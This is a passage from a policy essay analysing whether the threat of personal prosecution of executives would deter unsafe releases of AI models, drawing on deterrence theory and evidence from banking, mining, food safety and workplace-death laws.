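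The table gives the expected punishment for other values of p and s. The threat works only where the figure is above $5 million.

| Chance of conviction | Conviction costs her $10m | Conviction costs her $50m | Conviction costs her $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1m | $0.5m | $2m |
| 5% | $0.5m | $2.5m | $10m |
| 20% | $2m | $10m | $40m |

A legislature could raise p without changing the sentence. If it made releasing a model without certain tests a crime in itself, prosecutors would not have to wait for harm, and p would rise to 5 per cent. If it made companies name the officer responsible for each release, the chance of tracing the decision to her might rise from 20 to 80 per cent, raising p to 4 per cent. Neither change is enough alone, but together they would raise p to 20 per cent and the expected punishment to $10 million. The combined estimate is optimistic, because prosecutors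 often learn of a case because harm has occurred.

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment (p) has the same effect as doubling the penalty (s). Research cited in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) suggests that people respond more to a likely small penalty than to an unlikely large one. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen, a law professor at New York University, says the chance of detection is still too low to give companies a financial reason to prevent crime. She wants more employees to report it. At AI companies, too, protecting whistleblowers may deter crime more than lengthening sentences would.

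### Why fines on the company may not be enough

Fining the company, which usually gains most from the crime, may not deter it, because the fine has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of conviction. In Coffee's example, a company worth $10 million can make $1 million from a crime with an 8 per cent chance of being caught. Only a fine above $12.5 million would deter it, which is more than it could pay. Coffee calls this the "deterrence trap". It resembles the judgment-proof problem in damages suits, but it can arise even when the company could easily pay for the harm, because the fine must also make up for crimes that go undetected. Even a very large AI developer could face this problem. If a release was worth $5 billion and the chance of conviction was 2 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $250 billion.

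Coffee's solution is an "equity fine", which the company pays in new shares instead of cash. Oxford Law Blogs gives the example of a company worth $50 billion that must give a fund for crime victims shares worth 15 per cent of its market value. An equity fine would suit an AI developer with a high valuation and little spare cash. An executive with $100 million in shares would lose about $13 million through dilution. But engineers who held shares would lose the same proportion even if they had done nothing wrong, and an executive who had already sold their shares would lose nothing.

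A fine on the company may also have little influence on the person who makes the decision. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a manager may have retired or moved to another company by the time anyone discovers the wrongdoing. A personal conviction, by contrast, stays on the manager's record after a change of job. Other managers fear their bosses more than the law. Coffee imagines a crime with a 40 per cent risk of detection, which would put off most companies. A middle manager might still commit it if obeying the law meant a 50 per cent chance of dismissal for missing a profit target.

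Indemnification can cancel the effect of a personal fine. If fines and legal costs make up $10 million of the executive's $50 million, and the company promises to pay them, s falls to $40 million. If the only penalty is a fine, she has little left to fear except disgrace. Coffee's case studies suggest that even disgrace was limited in the 1970s, when companies rarely dismissed convicted senior executives, even those who went to prison.

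### What punishing employees adds

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, ask whether the state should punish employees when the company already pays for all the harm it causes. Such a company has every reason to make its employees careful, so state punishment deters them more only if the state can impose a harsher penalty than the company can.

In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. An employee can cut the chance of an accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent by taking care. This costs him the equivalent of $2,000 in effort and reduces the expected harm by $15,000. The company cannot see whether he is careful, and the most it can do after an accident is withhold his pay. He will take the job only if he expects to be $30,000 better off.

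| | Company withholds pay | Company withholds pay and state fines him $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, without an accident, that would attract a careful employee | $32,323 | $33,333 |
| His expected return if careful | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| His expected return if careless | $31,030 | $28,000 |
| What he does | Takes no care | Takes care |
| Company's expected cost, including liability | $50,000 | $38,000 |

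Without the fine, the company knows the employee will be careless and lowers his pay to $31,250, which is the basis for the $50,000. The company is $12,000 better off when the state can fine him, even though it must pay him more for taking the risk. Polinsky and Shavell would deduct his fine from the company's liability, so that the company does not in effect pay the same $100,000 twice.

The higher pay does not weaken the threat, because he still loses $100,000 if there is an accident. A promise to reimburse the fine would make him careless again. Polinsky and Shavell would still allow indemnification as long as the company and the employee together pay for the full harm, since the company then bears the cost of any carelessness it encourages. Some disasters are too large for the company to pay for, and there is a good case for banning indemnification in those cases.

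If the fine needed to deter an employee is more than the employee owns, prison can supply the rest of the penalty. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), who studied penalties for pollution, also treat prison as a second-best option in such cases. Because prison is expensive for society, Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only for negligence, while keeping the company strictly liable. Employees would then have a strong reason to meet the standard of care, since those who meet it escape punishment. If everybody does, nobody goes to prison. Mistakes by courts weaken this argument, because a careful person who fears a wrongful conviction may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work.

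The analysis fits an engineer better than a founder. Polinsky and Shavell doubted that even top officers had more than a few million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies, whereas some AI founders hold shares worth billions. A company could in principle punish such a founder severely by cancelling shares, so the threat of prosecution would add less. But a founder who controls the board is unlikely to allow this. Buell's *Criminally Bad Management* (2017) gives another reason to focus on managers, which is that they influence everyone who works for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that punishing a person deters nothing if that person could not have prevented the harm.

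### How liability can discourage monitoring

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argues that the company itself may respond badly to the threat of prosecution, because monitoring deters some crimes but also produces evidence of those that still happen.

Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company whose employees might break the law. Without monitoring, five of them do, and the authorities detect one crime in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the authorities detect half of the crimes, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. If each fine is $10 million, preventing two crimes costs the company $5 million plus the cost of the monitoring. Doubling the fine makes monitoring even less attractive. But if monitoring left only one offender, the company would expect to pay half a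 fine and might well choose to monitor.

The same calculation could apply to a developer deciding whether to keep detailed logs of its AI agents. The employees in Arlen's analysis behave better because they fear punishment, but an AI agent may not, so monitoring it has to work mainly by letting staff stop it before it causes harm. The more often they succeed, the fewer incidents there are that the logs could be used to prove.

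The solution is to make the penalty depend on whether the company monitored properly. If companies that monitor properly owe nothing, and the fine for the others is twice the cost of monitoring, the company in the example will monitor. Arlen and Kraakman prefer reducing the fine to removing it for companies that monitor, investigate and report, so that these companies still bear the cost of the harm they cause. Courts would have to decide what counts as proper monitoring, which is difficult when the product is an AI system. But even a badly defined duty should lead companies to do some monitoring, which a fixed fine may not.

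A sentence reduction can also be too generous. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, complains that American courts give large sentencing credits for compliance plans that have failed. It would be better to reward a developer for finding and reporting incidents than for having a plan.

Arlen's model concerns fines on companies, not charges against executives. She supports prosecuting responsible corporate officers, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*. But officers can have similar reasons to avoid creating evidence against themselves.

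### How executives might protect themselves

If a crime requires knowledge of the danger, an executive can respond to the threat of prosecution by trying not to find out about it. If the executive with the $5 million grant reads her safety team's warning and releases the model anyway, her chance of conviction is 15 per cent and her expected punishment is $7.5 million, so she delays the release. If she never asks for the warning, the chance stays at 1 per cent and she goes ahead.

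A duty to inquire removes most of the advantage of staying ignorant, because it holds an executive responsible for what she should have found out. British health and safety law does this when it punishes neglect. Hasnas (2019), in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, predicts that extending the responsible corporate officer doctrine would probably increase corporate crime. This is most plausible if the rule ignores how careful the officer was, because investigating would then give her no defence and might give prosecutors evidence. If she could defend herself by showing that she took all reasonable steps, she would have a reason to investigate.

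An executive who fears prosecution might ask staff to raise their concerns by phone, so that prosecutors have no written record of them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill lets a civil court draw conclusions from missing records, but that is harder to justify in a criminal trial, where prosecutors carry the burden of proof. A separate offence of failing to keep safety records would be fairer and easier to prove.

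Executives could also respond by blaming junior staff. Coffee describes senior managers who express shock at a subordinate's crime while continuing to demand the results that led to it. Naming a responsible officer in advance, as Britain's Online Safety Act does for information requests, makes this harder. The law should also require the officer to have the power to stop a release, or companies will name somebody expendable.

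Credit for reporting can discourage officers from reporting incidents if only the company receives it. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) explains the history of corporate criminal law by how risk has shifted between companies and their agents. A company that earns leniency by handing over an officer gives its other officers a reason to hide incidents. If, for example, reporting an escaped AI agent raises an officer's chance of conviction from 2 to 30 per cent, she will keep quiet. Officers who report promptly need some protection of their own, though it should not cover deliberate wrongdoing.

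Officers may demand higher pay for taking on the risk of prosecution. Polinsky and Shavell show that this need not weaken the threat. The greater danger is that the people who ask for the least extra pay will be those who worry least about causing harm. A defence for reasonable care would reduce this problem, because careful candidates would have less to fear.

### Why AI executives may be harder to deter

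Coffee thought individuals were easier to deter than companies, partly because managers rarely gained much personally from a company's crimes. Many AI executives, however, own large stakes in their companies. If a release would add $500 million to a founder's wealth, and s, the amount the founder would pay to avoid prison, is $50 million, even certain conviction would not deter the founder. But s would probably rise with the founder's wealth, because a billionaire would pay far more than $50 million to avoid prison, and another $500 million would change a billionaire's life very little. The threat may therefore be weakest for executives who are not yet rich and expect one release to make them rich.

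Competition raises the gain from releasing early. Suppose an executive gains $5 million from an immediate release if a rival is about to release its own model, but only $1 million if the rival is waiting too. With a 4 per cent chance of conviction, the expected punishment is $2 million, so she will release only if she expects her rival to. Threatening every leading developer with prosecution can therefore prevent an early release when threatening one company would not, though it would not restrain a rival abroad. Some companies may also take advantage of their competitors' caution. Coffee cites a study of Velsicol, a small chemical company that entered risky markets its larger competitors avoided.

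Executives also act on their own estimates of the danger. If the executive in the example thinks the chance of serious harm is one in 1,000 instead of one in five, the expected punishment falls from $500,000 to $2,500. The threat will therefore have the most effect on executives who are already worried, and if they resign, more confident people may replace them. Coffee reports role-playing experiments in which business people took greater risks in small groups than alone, possibly because groups are more optimistic. Those experiments are old and involved no real prison terms, so they are weak evidence about the boards of AI companies. Giving executives an independent risk assessment before each release would make an unrealistically low estimate harder to defend.

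The threat is also weaker when nobody at the company has the guilty mind that most crimes require. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests treating a poor safety culture as recklessness by the company. That would make the company easier to convict but would add little to the threat its executives face.

A model's worst effects may appear years after its release. An executive who discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year would treat a $50 million punishment five years away as equivalent to about $31 million today. By the time those effects appear, witnesses may have left and records may be gone. Prosecutors must bring most federal charges within five years of the crime. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by punishing something that prosecutors can prove soon after the decision, such as skipping a required test or signing a false safety statement.

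## What happened in industries where executives faced prosecution?

Governments have threatened executives in banking, food, coal mining and construction with personal penalties. Because prosecutors have charged few senior people, researchers have mostly studied fines on companies, or laws that took effect alongside new inspections. There is therefore little evidence that the threat of prison changes what executives do.

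### What the reviews found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies of how laws, inspections and punishments affect offending by companies and the people who work for them. Where possible, it averages the correlations between each measure and offending. A positive number in the table means that more of the measure went with less offending, and 1 would be a perfect correlation. The mixtures combine different kinds of measure, such as inspections and fines.

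| Measure and offender | Results averaged | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment alone, individuals | 11 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punishment alone, companies | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Mixture, individuals | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Mixture, companies | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the mixtures had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in offending between companies. The review is also weak evidence that mixtures work better than punishment alone, because the two intervals for companies overlap almost completely.

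All the results in the table come from studies that compared companies or people at a single point in time. Such studies can make punishment look ineffective, because regulators punish the worst offenders most. They can also overstate its effect, and the review found larger effects in the less rigorous studies. "Punishment" here also includes fines on companies, so the averages are weak evidence of what prosecuting executives does.

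In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues reanalysed this literature using 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single approach that significantly reduced offending by companies, though that result varied between types of study. Combinations of approaches reduced offending by both companies and individuals. They recommend regular inspections with some education for the industry, as part of a wider mix of approaches.

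A later handbook chapter, also called *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), concludes that passing new laws achieves little by itself and that arrest and imprisonment work inconsistently. It finds some support for very high fines, but only in the short term. The chapter relies heavily on the earlier meta-analysis, so it is not independent confirmation. *Protocol for Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out a plan for updating the original review, but no results seem to have appeared. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally and some repeatedly, but companies rarely faced criminal sanctions.

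### How often prosecutors charge individuals

Individuals often escape prosecution even when their company is punished. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which US federal prosecutors settled with a company instead of convicting it. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in only 34 per cent of these cases, and few of the people charged were senior.

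Garrett's figure does not measure the share of guilty people who faced charges, because a company can break the law without any one person having committed a provable crime. It also leaves out undetected crimes. If prosecutors uncovered one corporate crime in five, charged somebody in a third of those cases, and charged a senior officer in a tenth of the cases in which they charged anybody, less than 1 per cent of corporate crimes would lead to charges against a senior officer. The weak results in the reviews could therefore mean that executives do not fear prison, or only that they have little reason to expect it.

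### British banking

Britain's Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Each senior manager now has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business it covers. The usual penalty for a breach is a fine or a ban from the industry rather than a criminal conviction.

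Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* also made it a crime for a senior manager to agree to a decision, or fail to take steps to prevent it, while aware that it may cause the bank to fail. The manager is guilty only if the decision does cause the failure and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Cornerstone Barristers' *Reckless bankers to face possible prosecution* (2018) calls the chances of a conviction "somewhat remote", and there is no sign that prosecutors have ever used the offence. Few British banks have failed since 2016, so nobody can tell whether it has deterred reckless decisions.

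Regulators have used their civil powers more, but not often. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened 37 investigations into individuals under the regime between 2016 and September 2020. In 2018 it fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. Spotlight on Corruption, an anti-corruption charity, found that only 6 per cent of investigations under the regime had led to enforcement action. City AM reported in *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* that only two senior managers had received final notices, while 33 investigations were still open. It also reported complaints from lawyers and compliance advisers that long investigations could ruin careers without proof of wrongdoing.

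The case most relevant to AI is that of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, fined Abarca £81,620. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the PRA found that he should not have given TSB's board the assurance he did. The PRA did not have to show that he wanted the system to fail or knew it would. An AI executive who tells a board that a test environment is secure, without checking properly, could face a similar case under such a regime.

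The main official assessment is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 banks and insurers, and about 95 per cent of those that replied said the regime had improved behaviour. The PRA advises caution about these answers because a regulator was asking companies about its own rules. In a separate survey of bank employees, 66 per cent thought their leaders took responsibility when things went wrong, up from 58 per cent in 2016. That survey is more independent, but it had no comparison group, and its first figure dates from the year the regime began.

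Records of what companies did are less encouraging. In about four and a half years, companies reported disciplinary action against senior managers to the PRA only 16 times, although there were about 7,850 senior positions. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior post, though companies withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020. Managers' bonuses sometimes fell after serious incidents, but the PRA could not show that the regime had made this more common.

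*Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) was an early academic assessment of the regime. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), Hickman and Brener interviewed senior people in the industry. Some said that managers now made decisions more carefully and documented them better. The interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of enforcement was a failure or a sign that the regime prevented problems.

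The UK government has decided to simplify the regime but keep named managers accountable. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) aims to halve the regulatory burden, mainly by cutting annual checks on less senior staff and requiring advance approval for fewer appointments. This suggests that the government values assigning responsibility more than the paperwork, but that is a political judgement and does not measure what either has achieved.

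### Bankers who could lose their own money

Better evidence that personal liability changes decisions comes from nineteenth-century banking, though the liability was financial rather than criminal. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, bank presidents owned much of their banks' stock, which carried double liability. If a bank failed and could not repay its creditors, the authorities could take further assets from shareholders, up to the amount originally paid in for their shares.

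How much a bank president could lose depended partly on when he married. Under the old law, a wife's property passed to her husband, so his creditors could reach it. New state laws let married women keep their own property. Suppose a president had $10,000 of shares in his bank and no other wealth, and his wife had inherited $20,000. If the bank failed, he could owe another $10,000. Creditors could take it from her inheritance only if the couple had married before the new law.

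Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which makes it more likely that liability was the cause. The main weakness is that bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, for example by being younger.

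Unlike most modern executives, the bankers owed the money whether or not they had been careless, and they could not buy the insurance that protects directors today. The study therefore supports making senior people bear losses they cannot pass on. It provides no evidence about crimes that require a guilty mind, or about penalties that depend on a prosecutor deciding to bring a case.

### Workplace deaths in Australia and South Korea

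Industrial manslaughter laws punish employers, and often their senior officers, when serious negligence or recklessness kills a worker. The Australian Capital Territory passed Australia's first such law in 2003. Queensland followed in 2017, a year after accidents at a racecourse and the Dreamworld theme park killed six people. Tasmania became the last state to adopt the offence in October 2024, according to an updated version of *Understanding industrial manslaughter laws* (2023) by the broker Marsh. *The problems with Australia's industrial manslaughter laws* (Neilson, 2026) describes the result as an inconsistent patchwork that lawyers find hard to navigate.

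Sentences have often been far below the maximum. In Victoria, an individual can face 25 years in prison. In February 2024, a court there fined a company $1.3 million after a forklift driven by its sole director tipped over and killed a subcontractor. The court ordered the director to do 200 hours of unpaid work and take a forklift course, according to the Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Review of industrial laws across Australia*. He ran a small business and was driving the forklift himself, so his case was much easier to prove than one against the head of a large company. The NSW Parliament's *Industrial manslaughter laws* reports that New South Wales had won only four convictions for its most serious safety offence since 2012, all against companies.

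Austin, in *Stiff penalties for workplace deaths are doing their job*, argues that Australia's new industrial manslaughter laws appear to be effective. Safety Solutions' *Why industrial manslaughter laws are unlikely to save lives in the workplace* argues that nobody can tell whether even the oldest of these laws deterred anyone. Figures from Safe Work Australia, the government's safety agency, show about three deaths per 100,000 workers in 2007, 1.1 in 2018 and 1.3 in 2024. This trend is weak evidence for Austin's view, because most of the fall came before most states had the offence. The rate might have risen further without the laws, but testing that would require comparing states, which is difficult because a state with 50 deaths a year can expect swings of about seven by chance alone.

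South Korea is a better comparison. Under its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021, English translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute), managing officers can be punished if they neglect safety duties and somebody dies. The minimum prison sentence is one year, although courts can impose a fine instead. The Act took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 workers and for larger construction projects. Smaller employers had two more years to prepare. The table uses labour ministry figures.

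| Deaths in workplace accidents | 2021 (before the Act) | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger workplaces and projects, covered from 2022 | 248 | 256 | 244 |
| Smaller ones, covered from 2024 | 435 | 388 | 354 |

Deaths fell by less than 2 per cent where the Act applied and by 19 per cent elsewhere, the opposite of what would be expected if the Act had worked quickly. This is the most direct evidence against a strong early effect, but it is weak because smaller employers knew that the law would soon apply to them, and the figures are not adjusted for changes in how many people each group employed.

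Overall, worker deaths fell 7.1 per cent, from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023, but even the government would not credit the Act for the decline, according to Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*. Kang's *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (2022) shows that the death rate had already been falling by an average of about 6 per cent a year since 2000. Construction deaths fell from 341 in 2022 to 276 in 2024, but Bizhankook attributes part of that decline to a construction recession.

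### Signing the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires chief executives and finance chiefs of US-listed companies to certify their financial reports. A false certification can bring up to ten years in prison, or 20 if it is wilful, but prosecutors must prove that the executive knew the report broke the rules. The first chief executive tried under this provision was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him.

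Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys examined the accounts of about 8,000 American companies in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, companies did less to inflate their profits through accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay, and more through business decisions, such as offering discounts in December to bring forward sales from January. The second method was harder to prosecute because the sales were real. The study has no comparison group, and the Act also brought stricter audits and a new audit regulator, so the study cannot isolate the effect of requiring executives to certify their companies' accounts.

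In the summer of 2002, US regulators ordered executives at about 950 large companies to certify their accounts. A narrower study, *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, 2007), compared the share prices of companies that certified on time with those of companies that did not, and found no clear difference. Investors apparently learned little from the signatures, perhaps because they already knew which companies had problems. The study did not test whether executives checked their accounts more carefully before signing.

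### Two executives who went to prison

Stewart Parnell ran the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009. More than 700 people fell ill, and officials linked nine deaths to the outbreak. Prosecutors showed that the company had shipped peanut products after tests found salmonella, and had sent customers false certificates saying the products were clean. In one email about a delayed shipment, Parnell wrote "just ship it". A jury convicted him of fraud, conspiracy and other crimes in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. Prosecutors did not have to rely on the responsible corporate officer doctrine, because they had his emails as evidence.

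Parnell's case shows that prosecutors can win a long sentence when an executive lies about test results. Its effect on other food companies is unclear. In early 2015, a few months after the verdict, inspectors found listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas company. Prosecutors later accused its former president, Paul Kruse, of hiding the problem from customers. His trial ended without a verdict, and in 2023 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and was fined $100,000. Reported salmonella infections in the United States were no less common in 2019 than in 2009, at roughly 15 to 17 per 100,000 people. But laboratories were using more sensitive tests by then, and most infections have nothing to do with executives' decisions. Congress had also passed a major food safety law in 2011, so even a large improvement would have been hard to attribute to Parnell's sentence.

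Don Blankenship was chief executive of Massey Energy when an explosion at its Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Prosecutors alleged that he had put production ahead of safety rules he knew the mine was breaking, and that staff had warned miners underground when inspectors arrived. In December 2015, a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully break safety rules, a misdemeanour, but acquitted him of more serious charges about false statements. He received the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine, which was about five days' pay at his 2009 rate of nearly $18 million a year.

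American coal mines had 48 deaths in 2010, 20 in 2012, 12 in 2015, 8 in 2016 and 15 in 2017. Most of the improvement came before Blankenship's conviction. The number of coal miners was also falling sharply, and after the explosion the government began surprise inspections of mines with poor records. With so few deaths each year, nobody could detect a modest effect from his sentence. The threat of a longer sentence might also have deterred him more, but the law treated a conspiracy that endangered hundreds of miners as a minor crime.

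### Publicity without prosecution

Publicly naming a company costs much less than prosecuting an executive, and the evidence for it is considerably better. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about companies that faced fines above a cutoff, usually $40,000. A company facing a $41,000 fine got a press release, while an otherwise similar company facing a $39,000 fine usually did not. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compares what happened near companies on either side of the cutoff.

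After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations at later inspections, and injuries fell too. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The result applies strictly to fines close to the cutoff and mostly to local employers, who may have feared losing workers or customers in the same town. It also depends on inspectors, who find the violations that are publicised.

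Publicity also improved safety in mining. From 2010, companies listed on US stock exchanges had to include mine safety violations in their financial reports, although the same records were already public elsewhere. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, 2017) compared these companies' mines with those of unlisted owners. It found that the rule reduced safety citations by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while productivity fell by about 1 per cent. Large listed owners may also have been responding to the Upper Big Branch disaster, which happened in 2010. Even so, the evidence that disclosure had an effect is clearer than any evidence that Blankenship's conviction did.

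### Silence, caution and recruitment

Severe penalties can lead companies to hide accidents. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, a study of Korean workers, notes that many workplaces avoid reporting injuries, often to escape punishment or higher insurance costs. It did not measure how much of this underreporting the 2022 Act caused. Deaths are much harder to hide than injuries, which is one reason to trust the death figures more.

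Companies may also put effort into protecting executives from liability. Soon after the Korean Act took effect, the Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported complaints that employers were concentrating on avoiding responsibility after an accident. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees said that British managers had become defensive and quick to consult lawyers. Better records can help investigators as well as defendants, but they do little for safety if staff write them instead of fixing the machines.

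Fears about recruitment look exaggerated. When the British regime began, some bankers tried to avoid senior roles or played down their own importance, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. Eight years later, Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally thought the regime had done little to deter recruits, and did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money". But most interviewees had stayed in the industry and might not have heard from people who had left or never applied. The evidence is also about fines and bans, and a realistic chance of prison might put off more people.

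Personal accountability seems to make companies more cautious. Banks appeared more careful about taking risks in a survey of 60 senior managers by UK Finance, the British banks' trade group, according to Jones, a journalist. *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones and found that the American companies cut research and capital spending after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In South Korea, a study reported by the Asia Business Daily linked the Serious Accidents Punishment Act to lower spending on long-term environmental and social goals. Neither the American nor the South Korean study can separate the threat of prosecution from the cost of complying with the rest of the law. Taking fewer risks makes a bank safer if it stops making reckless loans, but may leave patients worse off if a drug company abandons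 a promising treatment.

### Which findings apply to AI companies?

The older industries had advantages that AI lacks. The table compares three of them with the development of the most advanced AI models.

| Industry | Clear safety standards | Inspectors | Traceable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut products | Yes; food containing salmonella was illegal | Occasional, and they missed the problem | Laboratories matched patients' bacteria to the factory's products |
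| Coal mining | Detailed rules on dust, gas and ventilation | At least four full inspections a year of each underground mine | Usually obvious |
| British banking | Precise on capital, vague on "reasonable steps" | Continuous supervision of large banks | Losses are clear, but many people share the decisions |
| Advanced AI | Few agreed rules on testing or containment | No US agency routinely inspects developers | Often good if the developer runs the model, poor if anyone can download it |

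Inspection is the most important difference. The reviews found the most consistent results when measures were combined, and the publicity in Johnson's study worked by spreading news of what inspectors had found. A criminal law for AI executives without inspectors would resemble the single measures that did worse in the reviews. Prosecutors would learn of a problem mainly when a company disclosed it, a victim noticed it or an employee came forward.

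Korea's experience with injuries is therefore a more worrying precedent for AI than its experience with deaths. If an AI agent reaches a stranger's server and does no visible damage, the developer may be the only one who knows, so executives who fear prosecution could easily keep quiet. A duty to report incidents, with inspectors who can read the logs, would need to come before criminal liability for executives or at the same time.

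Parnell's case applies to AI fairly well because the crime was lying about tests. Developers already publish safety evaluations, and prosecutors can use emails and test records to prove that an evaluation was false, even if people disagree about how safe a model should be. Blankenship's case applies less well. He was convicted of conspiring to break detailed rules that Congress and a federal agency had written over decades, and a prosecutor in an AI case would have few such rules to cite.

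The Sarbanes-Oxley results suggest that executives who had to certify a model as safe would probably stop making claims they knew to be false, but that some would find lawful ways to improve the model's test results, such as choosing easier tests. An independent body would therefore have to choose the tests. Britain's practice of assigning responsibilities in advance would transfer more easily, since a developer could name the person in charge of containment before a test, just as a bank names the person in charge of its computers.

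The British offence of causing a bank to fail would be a poor model for AI. Prosecutors would have to wait for a disaster, then prove that one executive's decision caused it and that the executive had known of the risk. Prosecution would also come too late to be of much use in the catastrophes that most worry supporters of such laws.
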